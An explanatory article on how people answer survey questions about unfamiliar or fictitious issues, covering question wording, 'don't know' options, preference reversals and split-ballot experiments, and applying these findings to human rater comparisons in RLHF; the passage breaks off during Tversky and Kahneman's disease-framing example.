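# Eliciting opinions on unfamiliar topics: how question wording, information and interviewer cues shape the answers

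## How people answer questions they have never considered

An opinion survey uses a sample's answers to measure what a whole population thinks. This works well enough when respondents have already made up their minds. On unfamiliar topics many have not, and a good share of them answer anyway. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, report that 37.5% of respondents in one study took a side on the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress.

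Survey researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter a non-attitude. They call it a pseudo-opinion when they can be sure the respondent has no opinion because the issue is fictitious or too obscure to know. Such answers are partly systematic. Support for one obscure bill more than doubled, from 12.5% to 27.5%, when a series of questions about inflation came just before the question about the bill. A few respondents may have read about the bill, a possibility that experiments with invented issues rule out. Psychologists have a fairly good account of how people produce these answers.

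### The four steps of answering

Tourangeau and Rasinski divide answering a question into four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgment, and reporting that judgment in the terms the question allows. *The Psychology of Survey Response*, a later book by Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Rasinski, keeps these steps and splits each into smaller operations. Effortmark's *Book review* lists filling in missing details as one of the operations under recall, and on an unfamiliar topic this can be most of what a respondent does.

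Part of understanding a question is working out which of one's attitudes it is about. The word "abortion" may be enough for someone with settled views on the subject, but a person who hears "Monetary Control Bill" has no attitude linked to that name and must guess what sort of thing it is. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a survey sample about the bill and noticed that the respondents most worried about inflation tended to favour it. They suspected that these people took it for an anti-inflation measure, and Tourangeau and Rasinski later tested this explanation with three questionnaires.

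| What came before the question on the bill | Favour | Oppose | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation questions in a block | 27.5% | 17.5% | 55.0% |
| The same questions, scattered | 8.8% | 20.0% | 71.2% |
| Neutral questions | 12.5% | 25.0% | 62.5% |

Compared with the neutral version, the block of inflation questions lowered "oppose" and "don't know" by 7.5 points each. The questions therefore probably changed the direction of some answers, as well as drawing answers from people who would otherwise have had none. In a replication with a different unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared once the wording made clear what the issue was, so researchers can sometimes clear up a misunderstanding by saying what the issue is.

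At the recall step, people retrieve only a sample of their beliefs, and the sample favours those that come to mind most easily. How easily a belief comes to mind depends on factors such as how recently and how often the person has used it and what the situation brings up. Most of these factors have little to do with how strongly the person holds the belief. Someone with no beliefs about the bill itself can fall back on beliefs about related subjects, such as prices, banks or Congress, or on cues in the room. Persuasion experiments that Tourangeau and Rasinski cite suggest that people who know and care little about an issue may rely on how attractive or credible the source of a message seems.

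Respondents who recall an opinion they already hold have little left to judge. Others have to rate each belief they recall on some scale, such as good to bad, give it a weight, and combine the results, perhaps by averaging. On an unfamiliar topic, they also have to choose the scale and the standard of comparison. For example, they could compare a bill with having no bill or with what Congress usually passes. Respondents who have never had to make that choice are likely to adopt whichever standard the earlier questions suggested.

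When reporting a judgment, respondents fit it to the options offered and often edit it for consistency with earlier answers or for the impression it will make. Respondents who have formed no judgment can still pick an option, and may do so out of politeness. Howe and Krosnick, in *The Psychology of Public Opinion*, describe an experiment about a proposed environmental clean-up plan in which some respondents wrote their answers down and put them in a sealed box, while others told the interviewer aloud. More people admitted to having no opinion when they answered privately, and the difference was largest among those with the least schooling.

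This last finding does not quite fit a scheme about memory and judgment. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) concludes that the four steps still generate useful research, but acknowledges that they neglect motives and the social side of an interview, which other theories have to explain.

### Sampling from mixed considerations

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, by the political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992), offers a model simple enough to help researchers calculate how far an answer will shift. Zaller and Feldman wanted to explain why people often answer the same question differently at different times. In a US panel study of 1980, only 45% to 55% of respondents gave the same answer when asked again six months later, and about 30% would have done so by chance alone. Philip Converse had attributed such instability to people who lack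 meaningful attitudes and choose almost at random. His critics replied that people have stable "true attitudes" which vaguely worded questions measure badly.

Zaller and Feldman thought that both explanations missed how ordinary people talk about politics when someone lets them talk. Their basic unit is the consideration: any reason for favouring one side of an issue over the other. The model then needs only three assumptions:

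- Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues.
- They answer a question by averaging across the considerations that happen to be in mind at that moment.
- Chance plays a large part in which ones those are, with an advantage for anything the person has thought about recently.

In a May interview, one teacher emphatically wanted more government services and spending because the schools were in crisis. Asked the same question in June, the teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention the schools. The teacher showed no sign of doubt in either interview. It would be odd to say that the teacher had no opinions, or that one answer was the true attitude and the other a measurement error.

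Suppose, for example, a person has ten considerations about a policy, six in favour and four against. Three come to mind at random, and the majority decides the answer. Of the 120 ways to draw three considerations from ten, 60 have two in favour and one against, and 20 have all three in favour. The person therefore expresses support in 80 of the 120 cases, or 67%.

If the wording of the question always makes one particular opposing consideration one of the three, the other two are drawn from the remaining nine, six of which are favourable. The person then expresses support only if both are favourable, which happens in 15 of the 36 possible draws, or 42%. The wording has turned a likely supporter into a likely opponent, although the person has learned nothing and given up no belief.

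In this example, bringing one opposing consideration to mind has the most effect on people who recall few considerations and whose considerations are closely divided. If the person recalls five considerations instead of three, support starts at 74% and the opposing consideration lowers it only to 60%. If nine of the ten considerations favour the policy, it changes nothing, because the other two that come to mind are both favourable. When an interviewer asks the original six-to-four person twice, with a fresh draw of three considerations each time, the two answers match only 56% of the time, even though the person's overall leaning stays the same.

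Zaller and Feldman conclude that people who follow politics should give more stable answers, and that people with one-sided views should be hard to shift. They cite work by Tourangeau and others in which question order moved answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and thought it important, but had no effect on everyone else. People who meet a topic for the first time are among the easiest to influence, because they may have only one relevant thought, or none until the question provides it, rather than several to average.

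Much of the evidence for the model comes from a 1987 pilot survey that reached 457 people in May and 360 in June, with questions on job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. A random part of the sample answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. The others said what each side of the question brought to mind before they answered. Depending on the issue, 36% to 48% of the answer-first group showed some ambivalence, compared with about 75% of the think-first group. The lower range surely understates ambivalence, because people were explaining an answer they had just given. The 75% figure may be higher than it would be in a normal interview, where nobody asks for thoughts about both sides.

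Ambivalent respondents also changed their answers more often, as they should if the model is right. On job guarantees, 91% of the answer-first respondents whose remarks all pointed one way across the two interviews gave the same answer twice, compared with 50% of those whose remarks divided evenly. The evenly divided group had only seven people, so the exact figure means little, but the pattern recurs on the other issues. The consistency of a person's remarks within a single interview barely predicted whether their answer would change, so respondents who sound sure of themselves may still answer differently the next time.

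The model also predicted that people would answer more reliably if they were made to stop and think, because they would recall more, but this prediction failed. Politically aware respondents' answers were no more stable from May to June after extra thought, although there was some sign that they lined up more closely with their general outlook. Among the less aware, the correlation between the two interviews was lower after extra thought, for instance 0.45 instead of 0.68 on job guarantees.

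The comparison is flawed because the answer-first version explicitly let people with no interest in the issue opt out. Among the less aware, 38% ended up without an opinion in that version, against 4% in the version that made people think first, so the two groups that remained were not alike. Still, Zaller and Feldman point to experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which people who had to give reasons for their attitudes then reported them less reliably, especially when they knew little about the subject. Wilson's explanation is that people asked for reasons think of those that are easy to put into words and neglect their feelings. Telling respondents to think harder about an unfamiliar topic may therefore make their answers less reliable.

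### Constructed preferences and satisficing

Zaller and Feldman studied issues that most people had at least heard argued over. Psychologists who study decisions have found something similar when respondents have all the relevant facts. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews the evidence that people often form a preference while being questioned instead of recalling one they already had. That preference depends on the considerations that come to mind, which depend on how they are asked.

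In the classic demonstration, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971, *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*) had people choose between two bets and later put a price on each. They repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents. In one typical pair, the safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Each bet is worth 9 chips on average, and players chose the two about equally often. But when they were asked for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the long shot.

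Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people price a bet by starting from the amount to be won and adjusting it down for the odds and the possible loss. They tend to adjust too little, so they price the long shot too high. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so the size of the prize influences them less. Later experiments fit this account. The share of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which are not measured in dollars.

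Standard theories of choice assume that two equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference, so economists had good reason to hope that preference reversals were an artefact. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible objections, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, and designed experiments to address them. The reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which an opinion survey has. The effect may differ in size when people judge policies rather than bets, but the gamblers reversed their preferences even though they had enough information, so supplying the facts does not guarantee that two ways of asking will agree.

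Respondents also differ in how much effort they put into answering. Herbert Simon argued that people making decisions usually settle for a satisfactory option instead of searching for the best one. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick applied this idea, known as satisficing, to questionnaires. A satisficing respondent hurries through the four steps that a conscientious respondent takes carefully, or skips recall and judgment altogether and takes the first option that looks acceptable. Krosnick expects this most from people with little motivation or practice who face a hard question, and questions on unfamiliar topics are usually hard.

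Non-attitudes, satisficing and constructed preferences are easy to confuse, partly because more than one term can apply to the same answer. A respondent who says "favour" to the Monetary Control Bill just to get on with the interview is satisficing, and the answer is a non-attitude. Another might reason that inflation erodes savings and that "control" sounds like restraint, and conclude that the bill is a good thing. This answer is a constructed preference, quite possibly based on a false premise. A third respondent, who has lifelong convictions about abortion but ticks "agree" all the way down the page, is also satisficing, despite having a real opinion to report.

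When a survey asks about an unfamiliar bill, respondents who are hurrying need permission to say "don't know", those who reason out an answer need to hear what the bill would do, and those who answer from existing convictions need less to read. Non-attitudes and constructed preferences differ in degree, since people who reason out an answer also had no opinion on the bill beforehand. In practice, the important difference is whether an answer rests on concerns the person would raise again next month or only on something the questionnaire happened to mention.

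### The split-ballot experiment

Researchers can find out how much the question itself contributes to an answer, although they cannot inspect a respondent's memory to see which of these things has happened. In a split-ballot experiment, they randomly divide the sample into halves and give each half a different version of the question. The halves should hold much the same opinions, so any gap in their answers too large for chance must come from the difference between the versions. Tourangeau and Rasinski's study of the Monetary Control Bill uses the same design with three versions.

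Zaller and Feldman cite a Cold War survey that asked whether communist reporters should be allowed to work in the United States. In one half of the sample, 37% said yes. Interviewers first asked the other half whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured, and 73% of that half then said yes to admitting communist reporters. With 500 people in each half, chance seldom produces a gap of more than about 6 points, so it is very unlikely to explain a gap of 36. Smaller effects need much larger samples, and distinguishing a 3-point gap from chance takes roughly 2,100 people per half.

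The method cannot show whether 37% or 73% is the better measure of opinion. It measures the net shift between two groups and does not identify the people who would have answered differently, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out unnoticed. The absence of a gap also does not prove that respondents have opinions. People who choose between two answers at random will split about evenly on both versions, which makes the question look robust.

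### Human judgments in AI training

Since the late 2010s, AI developers have used this kind of answer on a large scale, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a system on people's judgments because nobody can write down exact rules for a good reply. It starts with raters, many of them paid lay people. In a typical task, called a pairwise comparison, a rater sees a request and two responses from an AI system and says which is better.

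The developers use a large collection of such comparisons to train a reward model to predict which outputs people will prefer. Usually, the reward model gives each output a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater will pick the higher-scoring one. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a gap of one unit means 73%. The developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. The reward model replaces the raters in this step and scores far more outputs than people could read. It learns only from the raters' choices, which are recorded the same way whether a rater thought carefully or guessed hastily.

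Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that training AI on people's answers about their values is partly a problem of questionnaire design. People don't answer all such questions reliably, so machine learning is not the only source of uncertainty, and different ways of asking will interact differently with people's biases. For example, "Do you prefer A or B?" may get a worse answer than the same question with a relevant argument attached. Irving and Askell also worried about questions that need expertise the respondent lacks, or more thought than anyone can give them.

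They proposed bringing in social scientists and running experiments made up entirely of people, with some playing the part of the AI system, so that research on human judgment would not have to wait for systems that could hold a serious discussion. They were most interested in debate, in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Their intuition, which they wanted to test, was that a debate would amplify the judge's existing tendencies. A judge who can follow an argument and will correct a bias when someone points it out might reach answers that he or she could not have found alone, while a judge who enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed might end up further from the truth.

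In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply a question from survey research to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), asking whether a rater's choice reflects a preference at all. They would count it as a weak preference, and think it defensible to train on, if someone picks output A over output B in 75% of the contexts in which the pair might appear. They want developers to distinguish weak preferences from cases where the rater has no preference, and from cases where the choice depends on the order of presentation or the surface wording. Where one output is clearly better than the other, they think raters probably have stable preferences and the comparison records them. They have doubts about judgments on matters such as political neutrality, harmfulness or the right way to give emotional support, where a rater may be working out what the words mean while choosing.

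## Finding out whether there is an opinion to measure

The most direct way to learn how readily people answer without an opinion is to ask them about something that does not exist. Sam Gill, a marketing research director, did this in 1947 with an invented law called the Metallic Metals Act. He asked people which of four statements came closest to their view: the act would be a good move for the United States, it was a good thing but best left to the individual states, it was all right for foreign countries but unnecessary at home, or it had no value. The magazine *Tide*, which published his results that March, reported that 70% gave an opinion. Gizmodo later added that more than half wanted to leave the act to the states and about 4% thought it worthless.

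Some retellings give the share with an opinion as 60%, without naming Gill or the magazine. The 70% figure comes from *Tide* and became well known because Stanley Payne repeated it in his writing on questionnaires a few years later. Neither figure is strong evidence, because Gill did not report how many people he asked, how he chose them or how hard the interviewers pressed for an answer. Schuman and Presser later looked for documentation, found none and treated the story as an anecdote. Three of the four statements also treated the act as suitable for somebody, which favoured approval, and none let people say they had never heard of it.

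### Invented acts and obscure bills

Better experiments around 1980 found an effect about half as large. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati invented a Public Affairs Act of 1975, told people in the Cincinnati area that some people wanted to repeal it, and asked whether they agreed. Smith (1981) reports in *Nonattitudes*, a review of this literature, that 33% took a side. Interviewers asked other respondents, chosen at random, a filter question first, which was whether they had an opinion at all. At most about 10% of them went on to give one.

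Schuman and Presser asked about the Monetary Control Bill, described earlier, and the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, both real bills that hardly anyone could have heard of. In the basic version of the question, they said that Congress was considering the act and asked whether the respondent favoured or opposed it. The other version, quoted in Smith's *Educated Don't Knows*, added the words "or do you not have an opinion on that issue?" In a national sample, 26% to 31% gave an opinion when the question left out this option, and around one in ten did when it was included.

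Because the Public Affairs Act is invented, nobody can have an opinion on it, so the correct share of "don't know" answers is 100% and every other answer is a known error. Questions about real policies, even obscure ones, have no such benchmark. Offering "don't know" as an option also raises its share on those questions, typically by 20 to 25 percentage points. In the 1978 General Social Survey, a long-running US study, 4.7% of respondents did not place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative when "don't know" wasn't mentioned, compared with 22.4% when the question offered it. Some of the additional people presumably had no position, but others may have had one and chosen "don't know" because it was easier. The fictitious-issue experiments can't separate the two groups.

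In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (1986), Bishop, Alfred Tuchfarber and Robert Oldendick found that the share of respondents taking a side depended substantially on the form of the question and on what interviewers did when somebody said "don't know". An interviewer can record that answer and move on, or press the respondent to choose. A published figure for "no opinion" therefore means little unless the researchers also say which the interviewers did. The study also found that people who gave opinions on fictitious issues were more likely to give opinions on real ones, both domestic and foreign, so these experiments partly measure a general habit of answering.

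### Why the answers are not coin flips

Philip Converse thought that people without real attitudes choose answers almost at random, as if flipping a coin, possibly one biased towards "agree". If he was right, people's answers about an invented act should be unrelated to their other opinions.

Schuman and Presser found that answers about the obscure bills they asked about were correlated with confidence in the government, and respondents' asides showed that they thought the question was about something definite. Many respondents guess the subject from the name and then apply a general attitude. The guess can be wrong. Some people took the Monetary Control Bill for an anti-inflation measure, but Smith notes that it dealt with bank regulation.

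Smith lists two other ways people arrive at an answer. A few mistake the fictitious thing for a real one, though he thinks strict cases of this are rare. Others have no idea what the question means and pick an answer to avoid saying "don't know". They come closest to Converse's coin-flippers, though the answer options can still sway them, for instance if they tend to choose whatever sounds positive or safe.

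British respondents guessed differently from American ones. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, asked people in Britain about two non-existent bills with the same names as those in the American study. Among people who took a side, the Monetary Control Bill had two-to-one support and opinion on the Agricultural Trade Bill was evenly divided. In the American study, the trade bill had majority support and opinion on the monetary bill was evenly divided. A general tendency to say yes would not produce this reversal.

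Labour voters were significantly more favourable to the trade bill than other respondents who took a side. Sturgis and Smith suspect that the name made people think of aid and debt relief for poor countries, which were prominent in British politics at the time. This is plausible, but they did not ask what respondents thought the bill was about. All respondents had also just said which party they would vote for, which may have encouraged them to read the bill in party terms.

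Which account is right matters because random answers and guessed ones distort results differently. Suppose 900 people have real opinions on a bill and 60% of them favour it. If another 100 people answer by flipping a coin, measured support falls to 59%. If those 100 all guess that the bill is an anti-inflation measure and say they favour it, measured support rises to 64%, and a larger sample will not correct the error. Guessed answers can also fit with a person's other views and stay the same from one interview to the next, so a researcher who checks for consistency may well mistake them for settled opinions.

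### Who answers anyway

The American experiments partly support the expectation that pseudo-opinions come mainly from people who know little about politics and have had little schooling. Smith shows that on ordinary questions, people who did not finish high school are typically two to three times as likely to give no answer as people with a college education. On the fictitious and obscure acts the pattern reverses, and the better educated say "don't know" more often. Smith attributes this to the less educated being more confused about the issues, more willing to guess, or under more pressure to hide what feels like ignorance. When the question explicitly allowed for having no opinion, the gap between the groups shrank to less than two percentage points on all three acts.

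In August 2006, Sturgis and Smith asked about their two bills in a face-to-face survey by the polling company Ipsos MORI, randomly assigning respondents to one of four versions. Half were asked about the monetary bill and half about the trade bill. Within each half, some people said how interested they were in politics before the question on the bill and the others said so afterwards. The answer card ran from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with "neither support nor oppose" in the middle. It did not list "don't know", but interviewers recorded that answer when people volunteered it.

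Only 15% took a side on the monetary bill and 11% on the trade bill. Because between a fifth and a quarter chose the middle option, Sturgis and Smith think many people used it to signal uncertainty without admitting ignorance. Counting those answers as opinions brings the total to roughly a third, close to the American figures. So the apparent difference between the countries may be due more to the answer card than to national character.

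In the British data, people who described themselves as more interested in politics were more likely to take a side on each bill, while education made no difference. For the trade bill, each step up the interest scale raised the odds of taking a side by around 150%, so someone with a 5% chance of giving a pseudo-opinion would have about a 12% chance one step higher. People who did better on a short political quiz were less likely to take a side, but this effect was weaker and was statistically significant only for the trade bill.

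Interest and knowledge tend to go together, so it is odd that they predict different responses here. Sturgis and Smith explain this by arguing that saying you are interested in politics is partly a claim about the sort of person you are. People who make that claim also tend to overstate how often they vote. They may feel that they ought to have a view on a bill before Parliament, even one they have not heard of.

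The order of the questions supports this reading. Interest had a larger effect when people had to state it first, as one would expect if they then felt bound to live up to it. The difference appeared on both bills but was statistically clear only on the trade bill, so it needs replicating with more than two issues and a quiz of more than three questions. It is still a reason to be wary of the many political surveys that open by asking how interested people are, because, if the explanation is right, that question leads people to give more pseudo-opinions on later questions.

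### The case against "don't know" options

In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick and colleagues (2002) used nine experiments from three household surveys to argue against always offering "don't know", although the evidence above seems to support doing so. They worried that the option invites satisficing, even from respondents who could work out an answer with a little effort.

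If a no-opinion option removes people who have nothing to report, the remaining answers should be better than those from a group that never saw the option. For instance, they should be more consistent over time and respond more to changes in the question that ought to matter. Krosnick and colleagues found no such improvement. The option appealed most to people with little education, people who put little effort into answering and people who answered in secret. It also became more popular later in the questionnaire, which fatigue explains better than ignorance does, since people presumably do not lose opinions during an interview.

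This is good evidence that "no opinion" options discard some useful answers. It does not show that people held the additional opinions before the interview, because answers guessed from a bill's name can also be consistent. The experiments also asked about real issues, which respondents could often reason about. Nobody can form a correct view of the fictitious Public Affairs Act by reasoning, so in that case a "no opinion" option clearly makes the result more accurate. The value of offering the option therefore depends largely on whether the question contains enough information for someone to form a judgment.

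"Don't know" also covers several states of mind. In a US survey on wind energy, interviewers recorded whether people who gave no answer had no view or could not decide between the sides. Of these people, 45% could not decide. In other studies that Smith reviews, the undecided share ranged from about a third to four-fifths. Undecided people belong in the middle of the scale, but people with no view do not belong on it. The two responses also tend to come from different kinds of people. In the US election surveys of 1956 to 1960, the less educated were over three times as likely as the better educated to say they had no opinion, but somewhat less likely to choose "not sure, it depends".

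People also say "don't know" to hide an opinion. Smith suggested in 1981 that someone with an unpopular view might do this because it is more acceptable than telling the truth and less dishonest than claiming to agree with the majority. The political scientist Adam Berinsky later tested this idea on questions about race. In *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, he objects that models such as Zaller and Feldman's neglect the social side of an interview.

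Berinsky's main case was a question in US election surveys of the early 1990s about whether the federal government should see to it that black and white children went to the same schools. Respondents could pass if they had not been interested enough to favour a side. Berinsky used a statistical model to estimate how those who passed would have answered, based on what they had in common with those who answered and on how willingness to answer was related to opinion. He concluded that some opponents of integration concealed their opposition by saying "don't know", so polls overstated support for it.

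The error from leaving out people who don't answer depends on how many there are and how much their views differ from those of people who do. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people answer and half of them support a policy, while only a quarter of the other 400 would support it if they spoke freely. The poll reports 50% support, but the true figure is 40%.

Such models depend on assumptions that researchers cannot check from the survey alone. Berinsky therefore tried the method on the 1989 election for mayor of New York, in which a black candidate, David Dinkins, faced a white one, Rudolph Giuliani. The corrected polls came closer to the result than the uncorrected ones. This evidence is limited because it comes from one election, but most corrections of this kind are tested even less.

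In his later book *Silent Voices*, Berinsky argued that the bias is in the opposite direction on social welfare. People with less money and education are more likely both to favour redistribution and to say "don't know", so excluding those who say "don't know" makes the public look more conservative than it is. No single adjustment for missing answers will therefore work on every topic.

### Choosing a method

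A filter question is the right choice when the issue is remote and the researcher wants to know how many people have a view. A filter that sounds more demanding excludes more people, so "Have you thought much about this?" screens out some who would pass "Do you have an opinion?" Questions about a bill that respondents know at most by name should have a filter, as should questions about a new technology that the questionnaire mentions but does not describe.

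Offering "no opinion" as an answer is quicker and suits a questionnaire that mixes familiar and unfamiliar topics. It is especially useful on a screen, where respondents have no interviewer to tell that they don't know. Listing "undecided" separately is better, since a combined option cannot distinguish undecided people from those with no opinion. When the question contains all that someone needs to form a judgment, Krosnick's results favour leaving "no opinion" out, as long as the researchers describe the answers as judgments formed on the spot, not as opinions the public already held.

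Knowledge questions check whether people understand what they are being asked about. A study in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, found that 14% to 47% of people who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it. In a 1978 Gallup poll, 96% had an opinion on how important a balanced federal budget was, but a quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced. Of those who called a balanced budget very important, 65% knew that the budget was unbalanced, compared with 85% of those who thought it unimportant.

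It is harder to say which facts a person needs. Smith uses the example of the minimum wage. Someone who opposes it on principle can consistently reject an increase without knowing the current rate, so a quiz on the rate would wrongly disqualify them. But someone who does not know what "minimum wage" means probably has an opinion only about government or spending. Knowledge questions should therefore test whether respondents recognise the subject, and they should usually come after the opinion question. Bishop found that people claim less interest in politics after several hard factual questions, and a quiz at the start could also discourage them from giving opinions.

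Researchers can keep everyone in the sample and use a follow-up question to sort the answers by how strongly they are held. The pollster David Moore asks people whether they would be upset if the decision went against the view they have just given. This separates people who favour a trade agreement but would not mind seeing it fail from those who would be angry. Other pollsters doubt that the test suits every issue. It also reveals little about where an opinion came from, since a person can guess wrongly what a bill does and still feel strongly about it.

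Researchers can also include an invented item to estimate how much guessing the questionnaire produces. This deceives respondents, and explaining the deception afterwards is awkward. Sturgis and Smith, who asked about an invented bill, told only the people who had said "don't know" that it was fictitious, because they thought the news would embarrass those who had taken a side.

### Ties in pairwise comparisons

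Developers who ask raters to compare AI outputs face the same decision. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early and influential paper on RLHF, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of simulated robots and video games. People could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. When someone called a pair equal, the researchers trained the reward model to predict a 50% chance of each clip being preferred, which pulls the two scores together. They discarded pairs that people could not compare. It makes sense to treat the two answers differently, because only someone who calls the clips equal has made a judgment about them.

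In *Llama 2*, a 2023 paper by Touvron and colleagues at Meta, raters had to choose a response and then say how much better it was, on a scale whose lowest step was "negligibly better / unsure". This keeps every comparison and records some information about the strength of the preference, like Moore's follow-up. But the lowest step doesn't distinguish a rater who has read both answers carefully and found little difference from one who cannot follow the code in either.

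Without a tie option or a strength rating, a guess is recorded as a full win for one output. Suppose informed raters would prefer output A to output B 90% of the time, but 30% of raters cannot tell and choose at random. A then wins 78% of comparisons, and the score gap that the reward model learns shrinks from about 2.2 to about 1.3. The model still ranks A first. The error is worse if the raters who cannot tell judge by something visible, as survey respondents judge a bill by its name. If they pick the longer of two equally good answers 80% of the time, the reward model learns a gap of about 1.4 in favour of the longer answer.

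Krosnick's objection applies here too, perhaps with more force, because a rater paid per comparison can press "tie" and move on. Developers can test for this by including some pairs in which one answer is plainly better. Raters who call those pairs ties are probably not reading. Developers can also include pairs in which the answers differ only trivially. These serve the same purpose as questions about an invented act, since a rater who keeps reporting strong preferences on them is responding to something other than quality.

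Discarding every "can't tell" also has a drawback, which Berinsky's work illustrates. The remaining pairs are those that some rater felt able to judge, and the raters who feel able to judge a medical or legal question may not be typical. If they resemble the British respondents who called themselves interested in politics, some will feel they ought to know the answer.

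## Wording the question and the answer options

People who have never thought about a topic take much of what they know about it from the wording of the question. Some rewordings shift the results by more than 40 percentage points, while others make no detectable difference even in a sample of 29,000 people. Schuman and Presser, who ran many of the classic experiments, thought the effects of wording were idiosyncratic, so most of what researchers know about them comes from testing particular wordings.

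### "Forbid" and "not allow"

Donald Rugg published the best-known example of a wording effect in 1941. Some Americans heard the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and others heard it with "forbid" in place of "allow". Although refusing to allow a speech amounts to forbidding it, 75% of the first group would not allow the speeches and only 54% of the second would forbid them, according to CBS News's account of the experiment.

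Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. Hans Hippler and Norbert Schwarz later gave a more general explanation, that forbidding something sounds more drastic than not allowing it. Someone who mildly dislikes such speeches can therefore answer "no" to both questions, which counts as support for permitting the speeches on the "forbid" question and as opposition on the "allow" question.

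*Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) includes a December 1983 repetition, in which 37% would not allow the speeches and 19% would forbid them. Americans had become far more tolerant in four decades, but the gap between the wordings had barely changed, from 21 points to 19. Comparing the 75% who would not allow the speeches in the first survey with the 19% who would forbid them in the second would therefore overstate the change in opinion.

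The difference between "forbid" and "allow" also reappeared in 36 later samples from ten countries, as Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) note in *Lack of replication or generalization?* Their own experiment tested the word "freedom". In 1974, Schuman and Presser had asked Americans whether an opponent of all churches and religion should be allowed to speak in their town. About 66% said yes, compared with 72% when the question was about allowing the person "the freedom to speak". Silber and colleagues put both versions to 23,370 people in 11 countries.

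Adding "the freedom" raised support by 2.8 points in the United States and by 3.5 to 8 points in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan. It made no clear difference in France, Britain or the four Nordic countries. Silber and colleagues argue that the word raises support only where people especially value freedom. In the eight countries with suitable data, the effect was larger where people rated freedom as more important, but eight countries are few for such a test. Support also had little room to grow, since at least 79% of people in every country said yes without the extra words.

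The result fits Zaller and Feldman's model, in which a question affects answers by bringing a consideration to mind. The word "freedom" can change an answer only if the respondent cares about freedom and was not already thinking of it. In the countries where the word had an effect, highly educated people responded to it less, perhaps because they had already made the connection themselves.

### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

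The largest well-documented wording effect comes from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. Since 1984, random halves of the sample have heard different names for eleven of these problems. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, combined 15 surveys with about 29,300 respondents. The share saying "too little" was 43.7 points higher for "assistance to the poor" than for "welfare", and the gap was at least 38 points every year.

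The other pairs had much smaller effects.

| First wording | Second wording | Gap in "too little" (points) | More support for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | 43.7 | Second |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | 26.3 | First |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | 10.2 | First |
| Improving the condition of blacks | Assistance to blacks | 7.0 | First |
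| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | 6.4 | First |
| Improving and protecting the environment | The environment | 1.3 | Second |
| Improving and protecting the nation's health | Health | 1.0 | First |
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | 0.1 | First |

The median gap across all eleven pairs is about 4 points, and five of the gaps are below 1.5 points, so the "welfare" gap is not typical of ordinary rewording. Promising an improvement made a large difference for cities and almost none for health or the environment, perhaps because nearly everyone already thinks of spending on health as an attempt to improve it.

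One theory was that spending on "welfare" got less support than spending on "the poor" because Americans heard "welfare" as a code word for race. Smith tested this in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* by comparing answers to each spending question with answers to 20 questions about racial attitudes. Racial attitudes predicted answers about "the poor" just as well as answers about "welfare", so they could not easily explain the gap.

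Smith found better support for the idea that "welfare" makes people think of waste and bureaucracy. In most years, people who opposed more welfare spending were also more likely to think their own taxes were too high. When the question was about the poor, this relationship disappeared or slightly reversed. His evidence is indirect because the surveys did not ask about waste in government. He warns that a politician who saw only the welfare question might conclude that the public would accept cuts to public assistance, while an administrator who saw only the question about the poor might believe that existing programmes were popular.

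Rasinski, in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, distinguishes two explanations of why wording changes answers. The older explanation is that a loaded phrase persuades people, so it should work best on those who are less educated or lack firm views. Rasinski's explanation is that a new phrase changes what the question is about. "Law enforcement" may bring to mind police officers and parking tickets, whereas "halting crime" suggests safer streets, so even a well-informed person with settled opinions can feel differently about the two.

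The data favour his account, though the pattern is inconsistent. In 1984, answers to the two wordings about big cities differed by 33 points among people who had been to college and by 19 among those who had not finished high school. On crime, the gap between wordings was more than 20 points in both of these groups, but only 3 among people who had finished high school and gone no further.

### Gains and losses

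Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, described the same outcomes to students as either gains or losses. In the gains version, students imagined a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. They chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72% chose the certain programme.

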